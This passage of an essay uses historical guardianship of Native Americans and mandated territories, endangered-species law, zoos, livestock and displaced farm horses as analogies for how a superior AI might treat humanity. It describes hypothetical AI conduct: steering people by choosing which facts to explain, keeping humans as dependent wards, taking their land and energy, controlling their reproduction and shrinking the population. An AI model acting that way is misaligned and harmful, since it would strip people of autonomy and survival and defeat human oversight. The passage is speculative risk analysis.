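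Humans might also manage well in a world too complicated for them if an AI explained it. But supported decision-making assumes that supporters don't have too much influence. Hatch's friends could advise her, and she could tell when she disagreed with them. A superior AI could probably lead a person to almost any answer by choosing which facts to explain and in what order. Article 12's protection against undue influence would then depend on someone detecting that influence, which humans might not be able to do.

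### The Cherokee as wards

In 1828 and 1829 Georgia passed laws to divide up Cherokee territory, abolish Cherokee law, and stop Cherokees from testifying in most cases involving white people. It later sent armed men to guard the gold mines on Cherokee land. The Cherokees asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia. They had courts, a legislature, schools, farms, and a written constitution modelled partly on the American one.

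In *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall of the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that Indian tribes' relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian". In the same opinion, he reported that most of the judges accepted the Cherokees' argument that they were a distinct political society, capable of managing their own affairs and governing themselves. By the ordinary test for guardianship, people with that capacity should not be wards. But Marshall held that the Cherokees weren't a *foreign* state, so they couldn't bring their case in the Supreme Court, and he said the Court couldn't redress any wrongs they had suffered.

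Justice William Johnson, agreeing with the result, gave a plain account of a guardian's interest in keeping its ward dependent. The states claimed the exclusive right to acquire Indian land once its occupants gave it up. Hunters would leave when the game ran out, but farmers would stay and have more children. Every advance towards a settled life therefore weakened the states' claim, and would eventually destroy it. Johnson found it hard to see how the states could have promoted such an advance, or perhaps even permitted it.

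In *Worcester v. Georgia* the following year, the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Georgia ignored the ruling. In 1838 federal troops began to force some 16,000 Cherokees west, and historians commonly estimate that about 4,000 died.

### What guardians did with the property

The United States' powers as guardian grew as the tribes became less able to resist. Under a treaty of 1867, it could take more land from the Kiowa and Comanche only if three-quarters of their adult men signed. When commissioners failed to get enough valid signatures, Congress took the land anyway. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued, but in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the Supreme Court held that Congress could override the treaty because of its guardianship over Indian interests. The Court presumed that Congress had acted in good faith and called the sale a mere change in the form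 of investment. A private guardian who sold a ward's house against an explicit agreement could not expect a judge to presume good faith.

The Dawes Act of 1887 divided many reservations into individual plots, which the government held in trust for their owners. Tribal land shrank from about 138 million acres that year to 48 million in 1934. The government leased out much of the trust land for grazing, logging and drilling, and was supposed to pass the income on to the owners. Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet Nation in Montana, spent years asking the government what had happened to the money. In 1996 she sued on behalf of what turned out to be more than 300,000 account holders.

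The government couldn't produce a full account because it had lost or destroyed records, and officials didn't know how much it owed or to whom. One judge held two cabinet secretaries in contempt for failing to hand over documents, and in 2008 another concluded that a proper accounting was impossible. The government settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion, with about $1.5 billion for the account holders and most of the rest for buying up tiny shares of land. The plaintiffs had claimed many times as much, but the government, as trustee, had kept such poor records that nobody could tell whose figure was closer to the truth.

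Local guardians could be worse. In 1924 the Yankton Dakota writer Gertrude Bonnin and two colleagues published *Oklahoma's Poor Rich Indians*, about members of five tribes, including the Cherokee, whose land had oil under it. County courts appointed white guardians for many of them, and guardians and lawyers used up their estates in fees. Guardians and lawyers had more to gain from a finding of incompetence when the ward was richer.

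### A sacred trust

After the First World War, the victors applied the language of guardianship to colonies taken from Germany and the Ottoman Empire. Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant (1919) described their inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves", and their well-being as "a sacred trust of civilisation". "Advanced nations" would govern them under licences called mandates and report to the League every year. The League did not supervise the victors' own colonies in this way. The mandates fell into three classes. The peoples of Syria, Iraq and Palestine were supposedly nearly ready for independence, and those of central Africa were considered much less ready. South West Africa and the Pacific islands could be run almost as part of the guardian's own territory.

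Syrians, Samoans and the Herero had all run their own affairs before anyone put them in a class, but none of them had an army that could keep Europeans out.

Guardians profited from the trust. Australia, Britain and New Zealand held Nauru, a small Pacific island made largely of phosphate. They mined the phosphate and sold it to their own farmers below the world price. Nauru became independent in 1968 and later sued Australia over the ruined land. Australia settled in 1993 for A$107 million. South Africa extended apartheid to South West Africa and refused to give up the territory even after the International Court of Justice declared its presence there illegal in 1971.

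The United Nations replaced the mandates with *trusteeship*, whose stated aim was self-government or independence. It covered 11 territories, and the last to leave was Palau, a group of Pacific islands under American control. Palauans had their own elected government by 1981, but their constitution restricted nuclear weapons, and the United States wanted military rights there. The two governments agreed a treaty that needed approval from 75% of Palau's voters, and in repeated referendums it won a majority but fell short of that threshold. Palau then changed the rule to a simple majority, approved the treaty in 1993 and became independent in October 1994. The delay had very little to do with whether Palauans were able to govern themselves.

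### Who decides when a ward is ready?

In each of these cases the guardian decided whether the ward was ready, or strongly influenced the decision, and would lose control of something valuable if the ward was found ready. Such a guardian can delay independence without lying by asking for a little more evidence each time. It usually controls the evidence too. For example, a ward who has never handled money can't show that she handles it well.

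Even a selfless guardian will be tempted to delay releasing its wards, because people will see its mistake if a ward it releases loses her savings, but not if it keeps a ward who would have managed well. A cautious and kindly guardian that learns from its visible mistakes will therefore release fewer and fewer people.

Guardians have sometimes gained from ending guardianship early rather than delaying it. From 1906 the Interior Department could declare Native American landowners "competent", which made their plots taxable and easy to sell, and many soon lost them. In 1954 Congress voted to end federal supervision of the Menominee of Wisconsin, partly to save money. The tribe lost its hospital and began selling lakeside land to pay its bills. The problem is therefore broader than delay, because guardians end guardianship when it suits them.

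A superior AI could well have other uses for the land and energy that people would claim if they ran their own affairs. It would also have a better excuse for keeping them as wards than any colonial power had, because humans really would be less capable than the AI. That difference wouldn't make them incompetent by the legal standard for an 18-year-old, but it might make the excuse easier to believe, perhaps even for the humans.

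### How guardianship ended, and whether humans could end it

Courts helped Hatch and Cobell because the losing side obeyed. In *Lone Wolf*, the court was part of the government that acted as guardian, and in *Worcester*, the judges had nobody to enforce their decision against Georgia. A human court that ruled against a superior AI would be in the same position as the court in *Worcester*. The AI would comply if it was built to respect such rulings, or if other AIs made it comply.

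Political organization did more for whole peoples. The Menominee campaigned until Congress restored their status in 1973. In South West Africa, a liberation movement fought South Africa from the 1960s until the territory became independent as Namibia in 1990. Organized wards can win because guardians need things from them, such as labour, taxes, votes or quiet, or because suppressing them takes too much money and effort. Humans could organize too, probably faster than ever. But an AI that ran its own power stations would lose nothing in a general strike, and it could presumably predict one. Organizing would therefore be much more useful before humans became dependants than after.

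Rivalry between powers also helped some dependent territories become independent. During the Cold War, each side had reason to court new nations and to embarrass the other over its colonies. In 1988, with American and Soviet encouragement, South Africa agreed to leave Namibia as part of a deal that also removed Cuban troops from Angola. Humans might have a similar opportunity if several superior AIs disagreed. But rivalry has often just given dependants a new guardian. Nauru passed from Germany to Australia, then to Japan during the Second World War, and then back to Australia, without anyone consulting the Nauruans. AIs that could bargain with one another might also have little reason to include humans.

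Sometimes the guardian left because it could get what it wanted more cheaply without governing. Britain sponsored Iraq's independence in 1932 after a treaty secured British air bases there, and British companies kept their share of the oil. An AI might likewise stop managing people once it had what it needed. Whether that was good for them would depend on what it left them to live on.

Changed opinion is the hardest of these influences to measure, since it usually came along with the others. In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared, with no votes against, that inadequate preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". This rejected the readiness test that Article 22 had made international law 41 years earlier. Nine countries abstained, including Britain, France, the United States and South Africa. Many of the delegates who voted for the declaration came from countries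 that had recently been colonies.

Persuasion doesn't depend on the ward being strong, so it might be the only one of these methods that would still work against a superior AI. An AI trained on human writing would already know the arguments of Cobell and Lone Wolf, and might find them convincing. If it didn't, it would face no votes like those in the human cases, where former wards could vote at the United Nations and voters in the guardian countries could vote out a government that ignored them.

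## How safe is a species that people protect?

In 1973 the US Senate passed its version of the Endangered Species Act by 92 votes to none. The bill protected animals such as turtles, snails and whales, which cannot vote or strike. Human wards have usually had to campaign for better treatment or make bad treatment expensive. The animals could do neither, yet people limited their own power over them, largely because enough voters liked wildlife.

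A later government can undo what those voters wanted, and in 2025 and 2026 the US government set about narrowing the Act.

### How the Act works

The Endangered Species Act does little for a species until the government lists it. Anyone can petition for a listing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Legal Framework of the Endangered Species Act (ESA)* (2019). The Fish and Wildlife Service decides on land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service decides on sea creatures. They judge from scientific evidence alone whether a species is *endangered*, meaning in danger of extinction in all or a significant part of its range, or *threatened*, meaning likely to become endangered. There are 2,386 listed species, 1,680 of them in the United States, according to Li's lecture slides, *Endangered Species Act* (2026). Solmaz reports in *Trump administration lifts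 ban on killing, trapping threatened species* (2026) that more than 500 others are waiting for a decision.

The US Endangered Species Act bars anyone from "taking" an endangered animal without a permit, which includes harassing, harming, trapping or shooting it. The government also designates *critical habitat*, the places most important to the species, after considering the economic cost. Before a federal agency builds, funds or licenses something that might affect a listed species, it must consult the wildlife agencies. It normally can't go ahead if the project is likely to jeopardize the species' survival or ruin its critical habitat. A landowner who needs no federal money or permission is exempt from that rule but must still obey the ban on taking. Citizens can sue to enforce the Act.

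Congress meant protection under the Endangered Species Act to be temporary. The government writes a recovery plan for most listed species, reviews every listed species at least once every five years, and removes a species from the list when it has recovered. The states then manage the species, and the government helps to monitor it for at least five more years. The bald eagle came off the list in this way in 2007.

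Nearly 97% of species listed under the Endangered Species Act are still on the list, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Trump Administration Finalizes Endangered Species Act Regulation Reform*. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum treats this as a failure. Bittel (2026), in *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not*, calls the law remarkably successful because only 32 of some 1,700 listed species have gone extinct. (He was writing for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which is suing the administration.) These figures are compatible, because most listed species have neither recovered nor died out. Neither figure shows what would have happened without the Act. Some of the 32 had probably died out before they were listed, and some of the surviving species might have survived without protection.

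### A committee that can permit an extinction

In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped work on a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it would have destroyed the habitat of the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. Congress responded by creating the Endangered Species Committee, which can let a federal project go ahead even if it wipes out a species. The committee, nicknamed the God Squad, consists of six senior federal officials and someone from each affected state, and an exemption needs five votes. Mondaq's *Invoking The "God Squad" In A National Energy Emergency* lists what the committee normally considers, including whether there is a reasonable alternative and whether the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of the alternatives.

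The committee refused to exempt the dam, but Congress then exempted it in a spending bill. The snail darter survived only because biologists had moved some of the fish to another river and because others, which biologists found later, lived elsewhere.

In the decades before 2026, the committee met only three times and granted two exemptions, according to CBS News' *Trump administration exempts oil and gas drilling in the Gulf*. One exemption would have allowed logging in forests where the northern spotted owl lives, but the government later withdrew the request.

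On 31 March 2026 the committee met again, during a war with Iran that had driven up the price of oil. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the members that environmental groups' lawsuits threatened oil production in the Gulf of Mexico. They voted unanimously to exempt all oil and gas drilling there, under a national-security provision that nobody had used before. Patrick Parenteau, a law professor who helped write the original exemption rules, disputed the threat, since companies had kept finding and extracting oil throughout the litigation.

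Rice's whale lives only in the Gulf, and about 50 remain. Ships can strike the whales, and seismic surveys interfere with their navigation. A federal study found that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill killed about 17% of the population, as Nilsen (2026) reports in *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf*.

The exemption was still in force at the start of December 2026. In June a judge had dismissed a challenge to the government's analysis of the effects of Gulf drilling because the exemption made the case moot (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). Another court later dismissed three challenges to the exemption itself, ruling that only appeals courts could hear them. According to Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026), environmental groups can still appeal that ruling, but they have dropped their petitions in the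 appeals court that will hear argument on 6 January 2027. The remaining challengers there are oil and gas interests, and the dispute is about whether the committee can attach conditions that reduce the damage to wildlife.

### What counts as harm

The Gulf exemption covers one industry in one sea. A change to the meaning of the word "harm" affects land all over the country.

Suppose a company fells a wood where endangered birds nest, and the birds die because they have nowhere to feed. From 1975, US federal regulations counted that as harming the birds, so the company needed a permit. The Supreme Court upheld this definition of harm in 1995. The Trump administration proposed rescinding it in April 2025 and received about 358,000 comments. It published the final rule in July 2026, and the rescission took effect on 14 September.

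The Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026) gives the government's reasons, most of which come from Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent in the 1995 case. Scalia argued that taking a wild animal has always meant killing or capturing it, and that the other verbs in the Act's list describe things people do to particular animals. Congress dealt with habitat separately, by restricting federal projects and letting the government buy land. Two other justices agreed with him, and his reading of the statute is respectable, but destroying habitat can also kill birds.

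On the day the rule took effect, the wildlife agencies also told their staff that taking covers only a deliberate act aimed at a particular animal. Shooting a bird in the wood is still a crime, and federal projects must still avoid ruining critical habitat. But a landowner with no federal involvement may now be free to fell the trees, unless state law forbids it. Mondaq's *Recent Endangered Species Act Rule Deletes Regulatory Definitions Of “Harm”* reports that attorneys general from 21 states have sued, and its *NMFS Issues “Harm” Recission Guidance* refers to seven lawsuits in all.

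Habitat loss threatens more American species than hunting does. Similarly, an AI that promised never to harm a human might harm no one directly but still cover the world's farmland with data centres.

Other protections have changed with the president. From 1975, threatened animals automatically received most of the protections given to endangered ones. The first Trump administration ended this for new listings in 2019, the Biden administration restored it in 2024, and the second Trump administration ended it again from August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026). Species already listed keep their protections for now. Each newly listed threatened species will get its own rules, but the government has set no deadline for writing them. It must also exclude land from critical habitat if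 the benefits of excluding it outweigh the benefits of including it, unless the species would then go extinct.

Jonathan Wood of the Property and Environment Research Center, which sued over the automatic protections, says they gave landowners no reason to help a species recover, because the restrictions stayed the same when its status improved. He may well be right about some ranchers. But rewarding recovery helps only listed species, and the government had listed none in Trump's second term by July 2026, compared with about 60 under Biden (ABC News, 2026, *US cancels automatic protections for imperiled animals as critics warn of extinctions*).

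### Does protection work?

On the whole, conservation helps. Penny Langhammer and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2024, combined 186 studies containing 665 trials, each comparing places or populations that got help with others that didn't. In about two-thirds of the trials, conservation improved matters or at least slowed the decline. On two Florida islands, for example, removing predators soon helped turtles and terns to nest successfully. Some attempts backfired. In Australia, a ban on fishing in protected waters left fewer seahorses, probably because more of their predators survived. The true success rate may be lower than two-thirds, since people are more likely to study and publish a project that went well.

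Declines far outnumber these successes. *Measuring trends in extinction risk* reviews research based on the Red List, the main international register of species at risk. Between 1980 and 2008, 928 land vertebrates actually moved from one category of risk to another, and only 68 of the moves were improvements. Conservation was responsible for 64 of those improvements, and without it the overall decline would have been at least a fifth faster. Many animals get no help. In *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species*, Simkins, Sutherland and colleagues (2025) found reports of any conservation action for only 51.8% of 67,217 species.

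Even very small populations can recover. *Inevitable fates?* identifies 33 species of birds and mammals that fell below 50 individuals and then grew back to at least 100. At least 39 others have disappeared since the mid-20th century.

Mountain gorillas are the most hopeful example, which complicates the use of gorillas as a warning. They live in two small areas of forest, one in the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet. The Virunga population fell to about 250 in 1981. *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins et al., 2011) used records from 1967 to 2008 to compare two kinds of protection. Groups that had only conventional protection, such as patrols against poachers, shrank by 0.7% a year. Other groups had grown used to people, so guards could stay with them all day and vets could treat snare injuries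 and chest infections. Those groups grew by 4.1% a year, a rate that doubles a population in about 17 years.

The gorillas were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of protection, but Robbins and colleagues found that chance and differences in food or social life explained little of the gap. They attributed up to 40% of it to the vets and most of the rest to better protection from poachers. Surveys later found 604 gorillas in the Virungas in 2015–16 and 459 in the other area in 2018, a total of 1,063.

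The recovery took great effort, and more than 200 rangers have died protecting Virunga National Park, on the Congolese side. Tourists help pay for the work, and an hour with the gorillas in Rwanda costs $1,500, but visitors can also give them respiratory diseases. Damien Caillaud and colleagues reported in 2020 that as the number of groups in the closely monitored area increased, the groups fought more and killed more infants, and the population grew more slowly.

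### Gorillas and snails

In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Benoit Guénard and colleagues examined about 14,600 conservation projects that spent nearly $2 billion over 25 years. Vertebrates received about 83% of the money, and plants and invertebrates received 6.6% each. Most of the money for mammals went to large species. Only about 6% of threatened species received any funding, while 29% of the money went to species in no particular danger.

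People spend money to protect species they find useful as well as those they find charming. About half of what American governments spend on listed species goes to salmon and steelhead trout, according to a 2023 analysis by the Associated Press. Many people want to catch or eat salmon, and several Native American tribes have treaty rights to do so. The Virginia fringed mountain snail, which has neither charm nor value as food, received $100 in 2020.

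A keeper that sincerely believes in saving species may still neglect most of them. Even if a superior AI had some reason to conserve living things, humans would need to be among its favourites to be safe. We can't predict whether we would be from how people choose which species to protect, because those choices reflect a human fondness for large animals with expressive faces.

### Shooting owls to save owls

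The northern spotted owl lives in old forests on the Pacific coast and has been listed as threatened since 1990, when logging was the main danger to it. Now it also faces the barred owl, a larger and more adaptable relative from eastern North America. Barred owls spread west during the 20th century and push spotted owls out of their territory.

In 2024 the Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a plan to have trained shooters kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years to protect spotted owls. There is good evidence that this would help. In an experiment that David Wiens and colleagues reported in 2021, spotted owls declined by 0.2% a year in areas where researchers removed barred owls, and by 12.1% a year in areas where they did not. Animal-welfare groups have sued to stop the plan. In October 2025 the Senate voted 72–25 against a resolution to block it.

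The barred owls are only living where they can, and a barred owl presumably suffers from a gunshot wound as much as a spotted owl would. The plan makes sense only if a species' survival outweighs a great many individual lives. Many thoughtful people believe it does. Nobody can bring the spotted owl back once it is extinct, whereas the shooting would kill less than half of one percent of North America's barred owls each year.

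We don't treat people this way. When a language is dying out, linguists write dictionaries and open schools, and nobody proposes killing Spanish speakers to save it. This is because we think each speaker has rights that the survival of a language can't override, while most conservation law gives animals no such rights. An AI that wanted to preserve human variety, and thought about humans as we think about owls, might not object to culling some of us.

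### Life in a zoo

Captivity has saved species from extinction. By 1982 only 22 California condors were left. Biologists captured the last wild one in 1987, bred the birds in zoos and began releasing them in 1992. There are now more than 500, over half of them in the wild.

How well animals fare in captivity depends a great deal on the species. In a 2016 study in *Scientific Reports*, Morgane Tidière and colleagues compared the lifespans of 59 mammal species in zoos and in the wild. In 84% of the species, the zoo animals lived longer. The difference was largest in small, fast-breeding animals, which usually die young in the wild from predators, hunger or disease. Slow-breeding animals gained less, probably because fewer of them die early in the wild.

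Elephants did very badly in zoos. In *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (2008), Ros Clubb and colleagues used data on more than 4,500 elephants and reported median lifespans for females.

| Elephants | Median lifespan (years) |
|---|---|
| African, born in European zoos | 16.9 |
| African, in Amboseli National Park, Kenya, all causes of death | 35.9 |
| African, in Amboseli, leaving out deaths caused by people | 56.0 |
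| Asian, born in European zoos | 18.9 |
| Asian, born in captivity and working in Myanmar's timber industry | 41.7 |

Although the timber elephants worked hauling logs, they outlived the zoo elephants by more than 20 years. They foraged in the forest at night, while zoo elephants were often overweight and stressed. Moving an Asian elephant from one zoo to another raised its risk of dying for years afterwards. A 2022 study by Laura Scherer and colleagues found that adult zoo elephants now survive better than they once did, but that the survival of young ones has shown no clear improvement since 1960.

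The two studies should be read together. Zoos remove dangers, so they help animals that faced many dangers the most. They also restrict movement and company, so they probably do the most harm to animals that need a lot of both. Humans breed slowly, live long and have complicated social lives, which makes us more like elephants than mice. But a superior AI would know far more about keeping humans than European zoos knew about keeping elephants, and it could ask us what was wrong.

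An animal that lives a long time may still live badly. In 2003 Clubb and Georgia Mason found that, in captivity, carnivores that roam widely in the wild pace more and lose more of their young than those that roam less. They calculated that a typical polar bear enclosure was about a millionth the size of the bear's smallest home range in the wild.

Zoos that breed animals to preserve a species sometimes have no use for a particular animal. In 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe its keepers had looked after well for nearly two years, because the European breeding programme already had plenty of animals with his genes. The zoo had turned down offers to take him. It dissected his body in front of visitors and fed it to the lions.

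### Species that can't be left alone

A *conservation-reliant species* is one that would decline again if people stopped managing it. Michael Scott and colleagues estimated in 2010 that 84% of the species listed under the US Endangered Species Act were conservation-reliant, which largely explains why so few come off the list.

Kirtland's warbler came off the US endangered species list in 2019. This small songbird nests on the ground under young jack pines, mostly in Michigan. Wildfires used to clear the old trees and make room for new ones, but people now put the fires out. Foresters therefore cut and replant the pines on a schedule, and for decades trappers removed cowbirds, which lay their eggs in the warblers' nests. Although the warbler has recovered, it still depends on people to replant the pines.

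Other protected species are in a weaker position. KMUW's *Conservationists sound the alarm on Trump’s Endangered Species Act changes* (2026) describes Attwater's prairie chicken, a grouse that once numbered about a million on the coast of Texas and Louisiana. About 200 remain, and a breeding programme supplies new birds. Released condors die of lead poisoning when they eat animals that hunters have shot, so biologists keep recapturing them to test and treat their blood. In the Arizona desert, the US population of the Sonoran pronghorn fell to 21 in a drought. Williams reports in *Can Arizona’s Sonoran Pronghorn survive the Trump administration?* that captive breeding and other help have raised the total to around 900 across Arizona and Mexico. He fears that looser habitat rules will waste the effort.

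Protected species once lived without help. The prairie chicken needs a breeding programme because people have left it less than 1% of its prairie. Similarly, humans now feed themselves, but they might come to depend on an AI if it took over the farmland and rivers. The AI could then describe feeding them as generosity.

### How many humans would be enough?

A keeper that wants to save a species has to decide how many members to keep. One consideration is genetic variety, which small populations lose by chance. If a population starts with genetic variety *H*₀, then after *t* generations it can expect to have

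*H*ₜ = *H*₀ (1 − 1/(2*N*ₑ))ᵗ

where *N*ₑ is the *effective population size*. This is the size of an idealized population, in which every adult has the same chance of leaving children, that would lose variety at the same rate. Real populations have to be larger, since some members have many children and others none. In wild animals, the effective size averages roughly a tenth of the headcount. The table uses that ratio for humans too, which is probably cautious.

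| Headcount | Effective size | Variety left after 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 90% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 99% | 90% |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin suggested that a species needs an effective population size of 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 to preserve its ability to adapt. Some biologists now think both numbers should be doubled.

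Researchers planning hypothetical voyages to other stars have estimated how many people a ship would have to carry to sustain a human population. In 2014, the anthropologist Cameron Smith proposed 14,000 to 44,000 travellers, enough to survive an epidemic or another disaster on the way. In 2018, Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi reduced the number to 98 for a 6,300-year voyage, but only with controls on who had children with whom, and when. An AI that kept fewer people would have to control their reproduction more closely.

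All of these numbers are tiny compared with the world's population of more than 8 billion. An AI could keep 40,000 people, about one in 200,000, and claim with some justification to have saved the human species. It might not have to kill anyone if it could persuade the rest not to have children. If it stored frozen embryos, it could keep even fewer people.

A population of 40,000 would lose most of what people value about humanity. Divided among the 7,000 or so living languages, it would provide only about six speakers for each. An AI that cared about human culture would need to keep a much larger population, though nobody knows how large. An AI that cared about people wouldn't start by working out how many it could do without. Anyone who hopes to instruct an AI to "preserve humanity" should therefore probably specify individual people as well as the species.

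### How protected species score

Protection aims to maintain a species' numbers, not the welfare of each animal. A vet may treat a Virunga gorilla with a snare on its wrist because there are so few mountain gorillas that each one matters to the species' survival. In most of the wild, animals starve, freeze and get eaten, and conservationists generally think they shouldn't intervene.

A protected animal in the wild usually has plenty of autonomy, but it tends to lose it when its species is in serious danger. Biologists captured the last wild California condor because they decided that too few condors remained to leave any in the wild.

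A protected species has more *security* than its individual members. An endangered species has a written law, officials whose job is to apply it, and strangers who will go to court on its behalf, which is more than a pet dog has. But the keeper still controls the law. In March 2026, the protection of Rice's whale depended on the votes of six officials in a single meeting. A species also needs its protection to hold under every government, because no later government can bring it back from extinction. An individual animal has hardly any security if its keeper decides that the species would be better off without it.

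## Would a superior AI have reasons to keep humans at all?

When people wonder how a superior AI might treat us, they tend to think of mountain gorillas and well-kept dogs, which are among the luckiest animals under human power. Most of the animals that people control live very differently, and leaving them out makes life under a stronger species look better than it usually is.

### The animals nobody compares us to

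In 2023 Lior Greenspoon and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel published an estimate of the total weight of the world's wild mammals. The table combines their results with figures for humans and dogs from Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025).

| Mammals | Combined weight (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 |
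| Humans | 400 |
| Wild mammals in the sea | 40 |
| Wild mammals on land | 20 |
| Dogs, including strays | 20 |

The figures for wild mammals are the least certain, because researchers had population reports for only about 6% of land species and used a model to estimate the rest. But Our World in Data concludes that wild mammals make up far less than a tenth of the total under any of the assumptions.

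Only a fifth to a quarter of the world's dogs have someone at home looking after them, so the dogs Wozniak had in mind weigh about 5 million tonnes at most. Livestock outweigh them by more than 100 to 1. Weight also understates how many small animals people keep. Farmers slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, most only a few weeks old.

According to a later study by the same group, the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), the total weight of wild mammals has fallen from about 200 million tonnes in 1850 to 60 million. Whales and other sea mammals account for much of the loss, mainly because of industrial hunting in the mid-20th century. They have recovered only slightly in the 40 years since countries banned commercial hunting of the great whales. The total weight of domesticated mammals has risen by 400% since 1850.

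Being useful to humans made cattle and pigs very numerous, but it didn't guarantee them good lives. Some beef cattle spend most of their lives on open pasture and may do fairly well, while many pigs never go outdoors. Farmers normally slaughter both once feeding them longer would no longer be profitable.

### When tractors replaced horses

Working horses show what can happen to a dependant that stops being useful. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, wrote that the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to less than 3.4 million in 1958. Tractors worked faster and cost less to run. A 1943 study in the South found that using a tractor instead of mules cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half.

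At first, farmers probably reduced their herds mostly by breeding fewer foals. The number of horses and mules fell by 44% between 1920 and 1940, which is less than 3% a year, and a horse can live for 25 years or more. Slaughter became more important later. According to Csorba's figures, federally inspected plants killed about 3.4 million horses and mules for animal food between 1940 and 1958, roughly as many as were left on farms in 1958. Most of the meat went into food for pet dogs and cats.

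People kept some horses after they no longer needed them for work. In 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules used them on fewer than ten days. Many of these farmers had no tractor, but others may have liked having a horse. Several million horses live in the United States today, many of them kept for riding, racing or company.

People treat animals well partly because they find them useful or feel affection for them. They also admire some animals, believe that cruelty is wrong, and depend on ecosystems that animals help sustain. A superior AI might not share any of these motives.

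### Would humans be worth trading with?

In *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, disputes the claim that an AI would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. She argues that people would gladly trade with ants if ants could understand a deal and be relied on to keep it. Ants could clean places we can't reach, keep other insects off crops and mend small cracks, and they would probably accept sugar in return. Humans can talk to an AI and make agreements with it, so Grace thinks the comparison fails.

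Dogs may be a better comparison than ants, since for thousands of years they have had something like a trade with people, guarding, hunting and herding in return for food and shelter. But dogs don't negotiate the terms and can't easily refuse them, and a dog that bites a child may be killed. Being able to communicate with a superior AI wouldn't by itself protect humans from a similar arrangement. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2024 essay on the Sun, discussed below, asks how we could let dogs own property without someone immediately cheating them out of it.

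Bees are useful on a much larger scale, because many crops need them for pollination, so people would be foolish to wipe them out. Growers pay beekeepers to bring hives to their orchards, and beekeepers give the bees boxes, sugar syrup and treatment for mites. Yet American beekeepers often lose more than a third of their colonies in a year, and they replace them by splitting the survivors. This arrangement protects the supply of bees better than it protects any particular colony, and it would be at risk if machines could pollinate almond trees more cheaply.

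Economics seems to offer a stronger reason for hope. By the law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) illustrates the law with two imaginary countries. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

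| | Hours needed without trade | Hours needed with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 50 | 45 |

To save these hours, Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs.

Yudkowsky accepts the law of comparative advantage but denies that it protects humans. The calculation assumes that both countries will go on existing and ignores the possibility that Freedonia might prefer to take Sylvania's land. Horses could still do useful work after tractors arrived, but that work had to be worth more than their hay. Native Americans had plenty to trade with Europeans, but Europeans often wanted their land more than the trade. Humans would need food, space and sunlight. If an AI could use the same resources to run a machine that produced more, it would lose by trading with us.

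Humans might still be useful as a source of information. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) suggests that an AI might protect older species as insurance, in case they had qualities it couldn't reproduce. Human experience, for example, might depend on having a biological body. Van Belle has high confidence in this idea but acknowledges no empirical evidence supports it. The argument would also apply just as well to beetles, and an AI might be able to learn what it wanted from a small number of people.

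### Affection, admiration and principle

People spared some horses out of *affection*, and an AI might spare humans for the same reason if developers could make it fond of them. Hinton's maternal AI is one version of this hope. But such an AI might become fonder of altered humans or substitutes than of existing people.

*Admiration* is a less obvious motive, because it isn't clear what a superior AI would find impressive about us. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines humans begging a distant successor of today's chatbots to spare Earth. The AI replies that it is more impressed by whoever invented fire and language. It says that if it gave humans a planet, all the AIs that came between them would want one too, and it asks how much humans did to preserve the Neanderthals.

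The comment is satirical, but people do value the first of a kind for its own sake. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane is in a museum in Washington even though any modern aircraft can outperform it. An AI might value its makers in the same way. But the museum needs only one Wright aeroplane, and an AI with a collector's interest in humans might need only a few of us.

*Moral principle* could in theory protect every human, because it doesn't depend on an animal being useful, lovable or impressive. But people often set their principles aside when following them would be expensive. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognizes that even lobsters and octopuses can feel. However, the Act mainly sets up a committee to advise the government on how its policies affect animals, and the country still slaughters about a billion chickens a year.

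An AI might have no such principles. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so we can't assume that a cleverer mind would be kinder. Van Belle proposes that morality might increase with consciousness, but has low confidence in this. Even an AI with strong principles might not side with humans. If it thought a pig's suffering mattered as much as a person's, for example, it might close our farms.

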